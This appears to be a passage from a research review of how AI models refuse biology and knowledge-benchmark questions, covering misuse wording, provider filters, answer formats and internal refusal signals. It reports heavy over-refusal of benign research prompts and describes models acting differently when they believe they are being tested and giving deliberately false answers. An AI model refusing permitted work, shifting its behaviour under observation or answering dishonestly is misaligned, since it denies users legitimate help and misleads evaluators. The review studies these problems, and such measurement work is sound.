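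Meguimtsop and Acuna found differences in the same direction among the unedited prompts. For requests of the same openness, type of misconduct and user intent, refusal rates were about 33 points higher when the user asked whether an act was acceptable, 9 points higher when the prompt stated the hidden facts, and 7 points higher when it stated a motive. The figures for acceptability and motive are close to the experimental ones, so it is less likely that the rewriting itself caused those effects.

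The sample was not random, however. The 40 rewrites that Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked were probably among the more alarming ones, and the experiment has no data on how models would have responded to them. Anyone who uses a commercial model to reword benchmark items toward misuse will probably have the same problem. The intervals may also be too narrow. Sending 32 prompts to eight models makes 256 pairs. If those pairs were independent, the narrowest possible 95% interval around a rise of 36 points would be 30.1 to 41.9, and the published interval is barely wider. But eight models' responses to the same prompt are unlikely to be independent. Resampling whole prompts, as Jordan does with items, would account for that.

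### A single loaded word

Adding even one irrelevant word to a prompt can raise the refusal rate. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, inserted a single harm-related word into otherwise unchanged prompts and ran each version ten times. They tested eight open models from four families, including Qwen models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. On 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had previously answered, adding a word at the end raised every model's refusal rate, by 10 to 49 percentage points.

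Zhang and colleagues chose prompts that the models had answered before. Some of those answers came by chance from a model that often refuses, so refusals would tend to rise on a second attempt even if the wording stayed the same. To avoid mistaking that rise for an effect of the wording, the researchers reran the unmodified prompts alongside the modified ones and used the new runs as the baseline.

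Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at one model, Qwen3.5-4B, using 321 harmful prompts that it refused 39% of the time on average. The added word raised refusals by 32 points at the start of the prompt, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to pick out the word that someone had inserted by accident. The word raised refusals by almost the same amounts (31, 19 and 33 points) on prompts where the model could reliably identify it as out of place.

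Another test added either loaded or neutral words to 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The loaded words raised the refusal rate by 37 points compared with the neutral ones. The ten loaded words were those that an earlier scan of 71,583 words had ranked as most likely to cause refusals, so an ordinary loaded word would presumably raise it less.

In nearly all the refusals in that test (98.6%), the model treated the added word as part of the request. This complicates the matched-pair design, because the evaluator believes that both versions ask for the same thing, while the model may be declining a worse request that it has read into the prompt. In the yeast example, it might take "Sabotage" as an instruction. An evaluator would have to read a sample of the refusals, not just count them, to notice this.

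The words that cause refusals also vary between models. Zhang and colleagues ranked the vocabulary separately for each model, and the other seven models' rankings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with Qwen3.5-4B's. A rewording that strongly affects one model may therefore have little effect on another, so comparing models on a single rewording partly measures how sensitive each one is to the words the evaluator chose.

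### Prompts that look like tests

Benchmark items often look like exam questions, and a model may respond differently when it takes a prompt for a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied models whose written reasoning mentions being tested. They chose 55 harmful requests that had made the open model Qwen3-32B mention this especially often, and ran each one 500 times. Qwen refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of what it would agree to do.

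Those figures are only correlations, since a more alarming prompt could cause both the remark and the refusal. To test causation, Zhuang and Aranguri took one piece of reasoning with no remark about being tested for each of 52 prompts. They replaced a sentence in each with such a remark and had the model continue from there 50 times.

| Inserted remark | Refusals |
|---|---|
| About a test of abilities (5 wordings) | 48.8% to 61.6% |
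| About a test, with no kind specified | 58.7% |
| About a test of limits (6 wordings) | 60.4% to 70.7% |

Every inserted remark raised the refusal rate above the 42.3% seen in the original replies. Four of the five remarks about abilities gave lower refusal rates than the unspecified remark. All six remarks about limits gave higher rates than the unspecified remark, though three of those six differences were too small to distinguish from chance. A second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed the same general pattern.

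This experiment changed the model's reasoning, not the users' prompts, so it does not show that making a question look like an exam changes the refusal rate. It does suggest that misuse framing could also raise refusals just by making a question look like a check on whether the model will help. A plain question about yeast reads like a quiz, but adding a plan to wreck a contest may make it read like such a check. Nobody appears to have tested this with knowledge questions.

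### Biology prompts in two phrasings

The direct evidence from biology is weak. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), which began as a weekend hackathon entry, compared two ways of phrasing biology prompts for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One set of prompts briefly described a category of topic, and the other made an explicit request.

| Prompts | Phrasing | Number | Answered | Hedged | Refused |
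|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless biology | Category description | 23 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Harmless biology | Explicit request | 100 | 84% | 0% | 16% |
| Dual-use biology | Category description | 30 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Dual-use biology | Explicit request | 100 | 76% | 0% | 24% |
| Close to hazardous | Category description | 22 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Close to hazardous | Explicit request | 100 | 33% | 0% | 67% |

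The model refused explicit requests more often at all three levels, but it also gave full answers more often at two of them. For the prompts closest to hazardous subjects, refusals rose from 0% to 67% and full answers from 0% to 33%, because the model stopped hedging. Whether explicit phrasing made the model more cautious therefore depends on how the evaluator classifies a hedged reply.

The two sets also contain different prompts, so the gap could come from their content rather than their wording. The groups of category descriptions are small, with 22 to 30 prompts each. DeLeeuw sorted the explicit requests into direct, educational, role-play and obfuscated framings, and comparing these would be closer to a test of misuse framing. But for each framing, DeLeeuw published only a score based on the model's internal activity, not a refusal rate.

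The project is more useful for its warnings about method. A bug in the original grading labelled 29 of the 75 category descriptions as refused, but after DeLeeuw corrected it, none were. Refusals by another small model, Gemma 4 E2B, depended heavily on the prompt's formatting and the length limit for replies, so both versions of a pair need the same formatting and limit. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini refused 83% and 87% of the harmless biology prompts. Rates that high leave almost no room for misuse framing to raise them, so an evaluator could wrongly conclude that wording has no effect on these models.

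### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have reworded WMDP or GPQA questions to suggest misuse and recorded both refusals and accuracy. Such an experiment would show how much misuse framing affects a knowledge score. It would also suit the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that combines text and images, but it is less clear whether anyone has tried it there.

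Several studies come close to testing this. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* records refusals on reworded WMDP items, but the rewording removes the answer options and does not change the question's apparent purpose. *FramingQA* (2026) rewords questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics while keeping the facts fixed, and finds that models with high accuracy on each wording can still answer inconsistently across wordings. Its rewordings steer the model toward a particular answer, but none makes the question sound harmful.

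*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* used four prompts with different instructions and examples to vary how often models declined to answer. When a model answered the same question under two of these prompts, its answers were both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time. This suggests that a prompt can change how often a model answers without much effect on which questions it gets right. However, those models declined because they were unsure, so the result may not hold for safety refusals.

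The closest existing test to the missing experiment uses school mathematics. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tests models on EvilMath, a set of word problems moved into harmful settings with their mathematical structure intact. Each problem has a harmless twin, about something like magical creatures, that is used to check whether the model can solve it. A model that solves the harmless twin but gets the harmful version wrong may be deliberately dishonest. Such dishonesty could also distort the missing experiment, because a model that responds to misuse framing with a false answer instead of a refusal would appear to know less. However, EvilMath cannot show how much the wording raises refusals, because *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), which introduced it, reworded each problem until the target model refused, up to five times.

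For benchmark items, the neutral version would serve as the harmless twin. Suppose the 200 pairs from the McNemar example were knowledge questions, and the model got 150 right in neutral wording and 115 right in misuse wording. The raw score falls from 75% to 57.5%. Suppose also that, of the 135 questions it answered both times, 6 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. McNemar's test on those changes gives (6 − 4)²/10 = 0.4, which is far from significant, so there is no sign that the wording made its answers worse. Finally, suppose the model refused 50 questions only in misuse wording and had answered 37 of them correctly in neutral wording. Scoring those refusals as wrong would mark the model down on 37 questions that the evaluator has already seen it answer correctly.

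Running the pairs as both multiple-choice and open questions would show whether the effect of misuse framing depends on the answer format. Models almost never refuse WMDP's multiple-choice items, so the framing might have no visible effect there even if it greatly affects refusals of open questions.

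## Do refusals follow the wording, the subject or the provider's filter?

Refusals depend on the wording, the subject and the provider's filter, in proportions that vary between companies. The experiments on purpose, motive and loaded words changed a request's wording but kept its subject. Two biology benchmarks from 2026 vary the subject and give some evidence of whether the model or a provider filter refused. Filters cause most of the refusals in several leading models. Companies adjust these filters without renaming the model, so the same prompt can get a refusal one month and an answer the next.

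### Same task, different protein

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design. Each set combines one task, such as designing a molecule that binds to a given protein, with three different proteins. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein. The borderline version uses a protein from an organism that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens.

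In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent the 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. Other language models sorted the replies, and both outright refusals and deflections counted as refusals. Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.1% of the time and Kimi K2.6 94.6%. The average refusal rate across the models was 20% for benign prompts, 34% for borderline prompts and 42% for dual-use prompts.

The wording changes along with the subject, so that rise may not be an effect of the subject alone. In the sample set printed in the paper, the dual-use prompt labels its target in brackets as a toxin and a "select agent", the US government's term for a regulated pathogen or toxin. It also specifies different software and tighter binding. Weidener and colleagues checked that prompts in the three tiers have similar lengths and that no technical keyword appears in only one tier, but a bracketed risk label might still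 set off a filter.

Separating the subject from the label takes four versions of a question. A harmless example is "Which kind of microbe causes strep throat, a bacterium or a virus?", with a second version about anthrax. The answer is "a bacterium" both times. Each version can also include the words "a dangerous disease". Suppose a model refuses them at these invented rates:

| | Plain wording | With "a dangerous disease" |
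|---|---|---|
| Strep throat | 2% | 12% |
| Anthrax | 8% | 30% |

The label adds 10 points for strep throat and 22 for anthrax. Switching from strep throat to anthrax adds 6 points in plain wording and 18 with the label. An evaluator who compares only plain prompts about strep throat with labelled prompts about anthrax sees a rise of 28 points and cannot tell how much comes from the label and how much from the subject. RefusalBench's sample set has the same limitation.

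Refusals depend on the task as well as the subject. For human proteins, the four Anthropic models in the test refused 10% of structure-prediction prompts and 84% of enzyme-design prompts. For borderline organisms, they refused every prompt in seven of the eight task types but only 35% of requests for data-processing scripts. GPT-5.5 showed almost the opposite pattern, refusing 97% of scripting prompts and 57% of structure-prediction prompts across all three tiers. A simple list of forbidden organisms would not produce either pattern, but a reaction to words associated with particular tasks might. Weidener and colleagues could not rule this out because they did not test paraphrases.

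Models can refuse far more often when a prompt's aim is openly harmful than when only its subject is dangerous. Weidener and colleagues used the same pool of dual-use targets to write 15 more prompts that ask for help making something more harmful and give no defensive or medical context. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use research prompts and 96% of the openly harmful ones. For NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, the rates were 7% and 89%. Because the harmful prompts also ask for different information, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of misuse framing.

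### Why the overall refusal rate misranks models

Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, shows how well a test tells two groups apart:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

RefusalBench's main analysis counts a refusal of a dual-use prompt as a true positive and a refusal of a benign one as a false positive. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones, so its J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787. A model that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign ones would score 1, while a model that refused everything or nothing would score 0.

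| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | J, dual-use prompts | J, openly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
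| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Kimi has the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models and Grok is seventh, but when the models are ranked by J on the dual-use prompts, Grok is first and Kimi is 13th. The overall rate misranks them because refusing a harmless request raises it as much as refusing a dangerous one. Claude Opus shows the same problem. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, its overall rate rose by 16 points while J fell by almost two thirds, because version 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt and nearly all of the newly refused prompts were benign.

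J also has a weakness, because it counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct. Someone who wants a molecule that binds to a toxin may well be developing an antidote. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that, without expert review, they cannot tell whether such refusals were warranted.

The last column avoids this by calculating the true-positive rate from the 15 openly harmful prompts. The public leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, ranks models this way and calls the result the paper's headline metric, although the paper's main analysis uses the dual-use prompts. Grok comes first under both definitions, but Gemini moves from eighth to second and GPT-5.4 Mini drops from fifth to 16th. Some of GPT-5.4 Mini's drop may come from the grading, because a phrase-matching program graded the responses to the harmful prompts and could miss deflections that the language-model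 judges would have caught.

J indicates where a knowledge test is likely to be missing answers. If Grok treated exam questions as it treated these prompts, its accuracy on the questions it answered would mostly reflect harmless subjects. Kimi would answer too few questions in any subject to measure its knowledge well.

The paper's five authors all work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, and they present refusals largely as an obstacle to automated protein design. That may have encouraged them to choose a measure that penalises over-refusal. The code and all but the openly harmful prompts are public, so other researchers can check the main results.

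### System prompts and filters

After adjusting for task type and risk tier, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% interval, allowing for similarity among replies from the same model, is 5.7 to 78. Because the estimate is based on four models from one company, which may share filters, it is weak evidence of how providers affect refusals in general. Weidener and colleagues attribute the difference to everything between the user and the reply, including filters, rather than to the models alone.

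One of their arguments is that 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals had the same recorded reason, "safety policy". But their method assigns that reason automatically whenever a provider's filter blocks a response, so the method itself may explain the uniformity. The filter flags are better evidence, and every Anthropic refusal of the 15 openly harmful prompts had one.

Weidener and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. They reran 36 of the prompts on five models with four alternatives: no system prompt, a request for professional judgement about risk, an assurance that the user is a researcher, and an instruction to refuse when in doubt.

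| Model | Original | None | Professional judgement | User vouched for | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |

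Amazon's model went from refusing almost none of the questions to refusing 87% of them when the system prompt changed, while the two Anthropic models' refusal rates barely changed. Weidener and colleagues take that stability as a sign of a filter that works independently of the system prompt. But both Anthropic models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under every system prompt, so their refusal rates could rise only on the 12 benign prompts. Sonnet's rate on those rose from 42% to 62% when the system prompt vouched for the user. The 95% intervals overlap (30% to 54% and 49% to 73%), so the rise could be chance, but the data don't rule out an effect of the system prompt.

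The DeepSeek figures are also uncertain, because two of the three original judges were unavailable and one of the replacements gave the label "non-responsive" to 58% of the replies it judged, including long technical answers. The table therefore doesn't count replies with that label as refusals. If it did, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate without a system prompt would be 93% instead of 15%.

### Is surface text the trigger?

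*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests longer tasks that a model carries out with software tools. It has 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. In one of the fictional tasks, the user wants help producing a protein and attaches its sequence without naming it. The protein is toxic, but the model can find this out only by analyzing the file. One of the routine tasks names a snake toxin because the user wants molecules that bind to it, as in antivenom research.

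Wintermute and colleagues ran every task three times in 16 configurations, each combining a model with a harness (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions). Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the concealed hazards. The two rates correlated at 0.91 across configurations. Wintermute and colleagues infer from this that refusals have a single trigger, the surface text of the request.

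The correlation does not support that inference, because differences in overall strictness would produce it too. Suppose configurations differ only in how strict they are, and each refuses concealed hazards 80% as often as routine tasks. The correlation would then be exactly 1, whether the refusals depended on keywords, subjects or chance. The 16 configurations are also not independent, since eight use Anthropic models and all 16 rely on four companies' filters.

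Separate evidence suggests that models differ mainly in strictness. Marshall and colleagues analysed which of BioTIER's 542 prompts each of 52 models refused. One component, reflecting how often a model refuses overall, explained 61% of the variation between models. A second explained 10% and separated models that also refuse conceptual questions from those that mostly refuse practical ones. This analysis doesn't identify what triggers a refusal either, but it makes the 0.91 figure unsurprising.

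The design of the concealed-hazard tasks is better evidence that refusals follow surface text. Only the attached file reveals the hazard, so if a filter blocks a request before the model opens the file, it must be reacting to something visible in the prompt. But that could just as easily be the subject as the wording, because a prompt that names a snake toxin is also about a snake toxin. Outsiders cannot easily investigate further because Wintermute and colleagues have published only two of the 107 tasks and restrict access to the rest.

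When LatchBio saw Claude Fable 5.1 refuse partway through an analysis, the data or the model's own output may have triggered the filter. In 40% of these refusals, the model had already opened a common type of biological data file. On biosecurity tasks, however, most refusals were nearly instant, which suggests that the prompt triggered the filter.

LatchBio also found that refusal rates depend on the harness. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from the surrounding instructions or from how the model went about the work. The earlier Opus 5 generally refused more often in Claude Code, so an evaluator cannot correct for a harness with one fixed adjustment.

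Refusals also depended on the subject. Fable 5.1 refused almost all tasks on pathogen biology and some on interpreting human genomes, but it never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. On one drug-development benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks, far too few to measure its knowledge of drug development.

Several BioSecBench-Refusal authors work at LatchBio, which has a stake in these findings because it runs its own platform for testing AI agents on biology. Others work at American Wetware. Both companies would presumably benefit from models that biologists can use without interruption.

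### Provider blocks and model refusals

In most of the 16 configurations, provider blocks outnumbered the model's own refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model refused another 4%. Since only about 60% of the tasks reached the model, that 4% amounts to a refusal rate of roughly 7% on the tasks it received.

Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. In one GPT-5.5 configuration, the filter again blocked 40% of the routine tasks, but the model rejected another 20%, or about a third of those that reached it. The change in request apparently affected the model but not the filter. As in the misconduct experiments, though, a model that judges a task unacceptable has answered the question rather than refused it.

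GPT-5.5 and Grok rejected only slightly more of the concealed hazards when asked for a verdict (14.5% to 19.6%) than when asked to do the work (13%). With 138 runs per configuration, the difference is about two to nine rejections. Wintermute and colleagues call these estimates preliminary because the filters left few decisions to the models.

The distinction also matters when evaluators compare companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index in December that tests proprietary models through their developers' own services. It tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local computers without safety filters, to imitate a determined attacker who would have no reason to install one. A proprietary model's score therefore reflects both the model and its filter, while an open-weight model's score reflects the model alone. A gap between the two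 scores does not show that one developer trained its model to refuse more reliably.

The index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusal rate. With equal weights, this average would be (1 + J)/2 and would rank models as J does. With a weight of, say, 70% on the refusal rate, a model that refuses everything scores 70 and one that answers everything scores 30, although J is 0 for both. Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both have their own models.

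### Unchanged prompts, changing refusals

On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues reran BioTIER on four models they had tested in May, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Risky prompts refused, May | Risky prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Changes in how the graders behaved are unlikely to explain these shifts, because one rate rose, two fell and one did not change. Answer rates on the harmless prompts moved by at most about 2 points. None of Gemini's refusals in May came from a provider block, but nearly all of its refusals in July did, so Google had probably added or tightened a filter.

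SecureBio's later *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while still refusing about 99% of the risky ones. Its J therefore rose from about 0.36 to 0.56. From early October, Grok 4.7's refusals of risky prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio traced both changes to provider blocks. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, though Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the prompts or the analysis.

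Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for what Fable 5's biology filter should block, produced new training data from them and retrained the filter. In August the company announced that biology-related fallbacks to Claude Opus 5 had dropped by about 85% across its products. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to Opus 5.

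The 85% figure comes from Anthropic's own testing, reported in a product announcement, and may not apply to benchmarks. If 85 of every 100 blocked requests were everyday health questions and 15 were professional research, unblocking all the health questions would cut fallbacks by 85% but make no difference on a test made up entirely of research questions. This fits LatchBio's results from less than four weeks after the announcement, when Fable 5.1 still refused nearly all the tasks on LatchBio's therapeutics and biosecurity benchmarks.

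### Comparing scores from different dates

Adjusting a filter can make a model look more or less knowledgeable when its knowledge has not changed. Suppose a filter blocks 40 of 100 questions in June, and the model gets 54 of the other 60 right. By September the filter blocks only 10. The model gets the same 54 right and also 18 of the 30 newly unblocked questions, which are harder. Its accuracy rises from 54% to 72% on all 100 questions but falls from 90% to 80% on the unblocked ones.

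| | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as wrong | 54% | 72% |
| Accuracy among answered items | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy on the 60 items answered both times | 90% | 90% |
| Worst-case bounds on the whole test | 54% to 94% | 72% to 82% |

One scoring rule shows a gain of 18 points and another a loss of 10. Only the comparison on the shared items shows no change, and it is limited to the questions that the stricter filter allowed. If the evaluator knows that the model itself is the same, the September run also measures it better, because its bounds are much narrower.

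The same problem affects comparisons between models. If an evaluator tests one model in June and a rival in September, the gap between their results includes the effect of any changes to the filters in between. Retesting both on the same day removes that effect, provided both are still available. Comparisons between studies are harder to correct. RefusalBench dates from May and BioSecBench-Refusal from July. GPT-5.5's refusals on BioTIER fell by 15 points between those months, so the two benchmarks may have tested GPT-5.5 behind different safeguards.

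A filter change can also distort comparisons between matched pairs. If an evaluator had sent Opus 5.5 the neutral versions of harmless biology questions on 29 October and the misuse versions on 5 November, the looser filter could have hidden a real effect of the wording or even made it appear reversed. Sending both versions in random order during the same session prevents this.

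## Why do models answer multiple-choice questions that they refuse in open form?

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, usually refuses some WMDP questions when it has to write its own answer. When the same questions come with four options and an instruction to reply with a letter, it almost always picks a letter. The instruction appears to matter more than the options. The multiple-choice format helps researchers measure knowledge, because refusals no longer lower the score, but they can learn almost nothing from it about how often the model would refuse the same questions from an ordinary user.

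### The same items with and without options

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues gave all 3,668 WMDP items to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in both multiple-choice and open form. They made the open versions by removing the answer options and rewording the 830 items (23%) that referred to them. For example, "Which of the following stains" would become "Which stain".

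In open form, the researchers sampled 10 replies per item from Llama and 8 from Qwen, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". In multiple-choice form, they looked only at the model's most likely first token, and counted a refusal if it was anything other than A, B, C or D.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Open replies | 36,680 | 29,344 |
| Refusals in open form | 3,713 (10.1%) | 375 (1.3%) |
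| Refusals in multiple-choice form | Near zero | Near zero |

Epifantsev and colleagues sorted Llama's items into those it never refused in open form, those it refused in 1 to 5 of the 10 runs, and those it refused in 6 or more. Even in the last group, Llama almost never refused the multiple-choice version, and its multiple-choice accuracy was about the same in all three groups. If Llama had avoided answering the sensitive items by picking letters at random, its accuracy on them would have dropped towards 25%.

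The equal accuracy is also evidence about whether refusals are missing not at random. On WMDP, Llama's multiple-choice accuracy does not appear lower on the items it refuses in open form, so its accuracy on answered items may be close to its accuracy on the whole test. This evidence is not conclusive, because a small correlation could exist without reaching statistical significance. The evidence is even weaker for Qwen, because the later analyses included only 67 items it refused. Qwen answered 40 of these (60%) correctly in multiple-choice form, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 71%.

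Another difference is that the researchers sampled replies in the open form but counted only the most likely token in the multiple-choice form. If Llama would refuse an item 40% of the time in either form, sampling should produce about four refusals in ten replies, but counting only the most likely token would produce none. This cannot explain the items that Llama refused most of the time. When Epifantsev and colleagues examined a set of those items in multiple-choice form, Llama gave its usual first word for a refusal a probability of less than 1%.

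### Letter probabilities and written answers

WMDP's original scoring method could not have detected this change, because it compares only the probabilities of the four letters. Suppose a model reads the harmless question about the Gram stain, where the correct answer is A, and gives these invented probabilities for its first token:

| First token | "I" | A | B | C | D | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
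| Probability | 70% | 12% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 10% |

Li and colleagues' method records A and marks the model correct. Epifantsev and colleagues' method takes the most likely of all possible tokens, which is "I", and records a refusal. Someone who reads the full reply, "I can't help with that", also records a refusal. Li and colleagues' method gives reasonable evidence of knowledge here, since the model ranks the right answer above the wrong ones, but a user would not get that answer.

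Researchers still use the letter method. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), a paper on training models to forget hazardous knowledge, takes the most probable option as the model's answer to each WMDP question and treats lower accuracy as a sign of more thorough forgetting.

When a model does answer, its written answer can also differ from the letter it gives the highest probability. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared written answers with letter probabilities for six models on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on 414 survey questions about public issues. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the most probable letter differed from the written response on 66.2% of the survey questions and 51.4% of the MMLU questions. Its MMLU accuracy was 41.0% from written answers but 34.9% from letter probabilities. The 70-billion-parameter version had a smaller mismatch on MMLU, 13.2%, and its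 two accuracies differed by less than 2 points.

Grading a model by its first token instead of its written answer can hide much of what it knows. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Google's Gemma-7b scores 50.8% on MMLU from its written answers but 30.2% from its first token, only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

Some of the mismatches Wang and colleagues found were refusals. Llama-2-7b-Chat refused about half of the survey questions and every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" section, which consists of ordinary exam questions about right and wrong. Its written answers therefore scored zero in that section, although the letter method still gave it a score.

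An evaluator who uses probabilities can compare those of the option letters or those of each option's full text. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), this choice can also change the conclusion about whether a model has lost its knowledge of WMDP's subjects.

Epifantsev and colleagues' method avoids most of these problems because it uses the most likely token overall, which is the first token the model writes if it always chooses the most likely one. The method would still miss a reply that starts with an answer letter and then becomes a refusal.

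### Reading the model layer by layer

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), and only the last one produces the probabilities for the next token. The tuned lens estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. Researchers train a small translator for each layer to reproduce the final prediction from that layer's internal state. They can then see how the prediction changes from one layer to the next.

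In multiple-choice form, the probability of the refusal word stayed near zero in every layer. The probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, and the jump looked the same whether or not the model refused the item in open form. In open form, the probability of the refusal word rose gradually, starting at about layer 11 in Llama and layer 16 in Qwen, and it rose further for items that the model refused more often.

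Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that a fast process for choosing a letter suppresses a slower process that would otherwise lead to a refusal. The timing only partly supports this. In open form, refusal starts to build several layers before the point where the letter jumps in multiple-choice form. If choosing a letter were the only thing suppressing refusal, some refusal should also appear in those earlier layers in multiple-choice form, but none does. Something in the prompt therefore seems to act before the model settles on a letter. The comparison is inexact because the researchers trained a separate lens for each form.

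The refusal word is also an imperfect sign of refusal. For Llama it is "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. Because other replies were far more common, only about 87% of the replies that began with "I" were refusals. For Qwen the refusal words are "I" and "As", which opened 94.4% of its refusals and 0.8% of its other replies. But Qwen refused so rarely that only about 60% of the replies that began with those words were refusals.

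### The refusal direction

Another way to look for refusal inside a model is to compare its internal state with a "refusal direction". At each layer, the model's state is a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. They average the states for prompts that the model refused and for prompts that it did not, and subtract:

refusal direction r = average state (refused) − average state (not refused)

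Cosine similarity measures how closely the state h for a new prompt lines up with this direction:

similarity = (h · r) / (|h| |r|)

The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Epifantsev and colleagues calculated r from a separate collection of harmful and harmless prompts, then measured the similarity for WMDP items. In Llama, at the layer where the signal was strongest, they found:

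| Prompts | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless comparison prompts | About 0.03 |
| Usually refused WMDP items, in multiple-choice form | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| The same items in open form | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Harmful comparison prompts | About 0.34 |

The contrast between the two forms is larger than the threefold difference the paper describes, because even harmless prompts score 0.03. On a scale where harmless prompts are at 0% and harmful ones at 100%, the open items are at 26% to 29% and the multiple-choice versions at 2% to 3%. The difference is already present several layers before the letter's probability jumps, which again suggests that the prompt suppresses refusal before the model has chosen an answer.

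The open items are still much closer to the harmless prompts than to the harmful ones, even though Llama usually refuses them. One reason may be that the refusal direction came from general harmful requests rather than technical questions. Another may be that a model has more than one kind of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*) tested the 2024 idea of a single refusal direction on 11 categories of prompt, including harmful requests, unanswerable questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. Each category had its own direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated. The directions for the safety categories were more alike, but a low similarity to one direction still does not rule out other kinds of refusal.

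The model may still have detected the danger, since *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents evidence that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. In Qwen, the similarities for both forms were close to zero, and Epifantsev and colleagues call that result suggestive at best.

### Disabling the heads that choose a letter

The lens and the refusal direction show only correlations. To test for a cause, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled some of Llama's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. If choosing a letter suppresses refusal, disrupting that choice should bring some refusals back.

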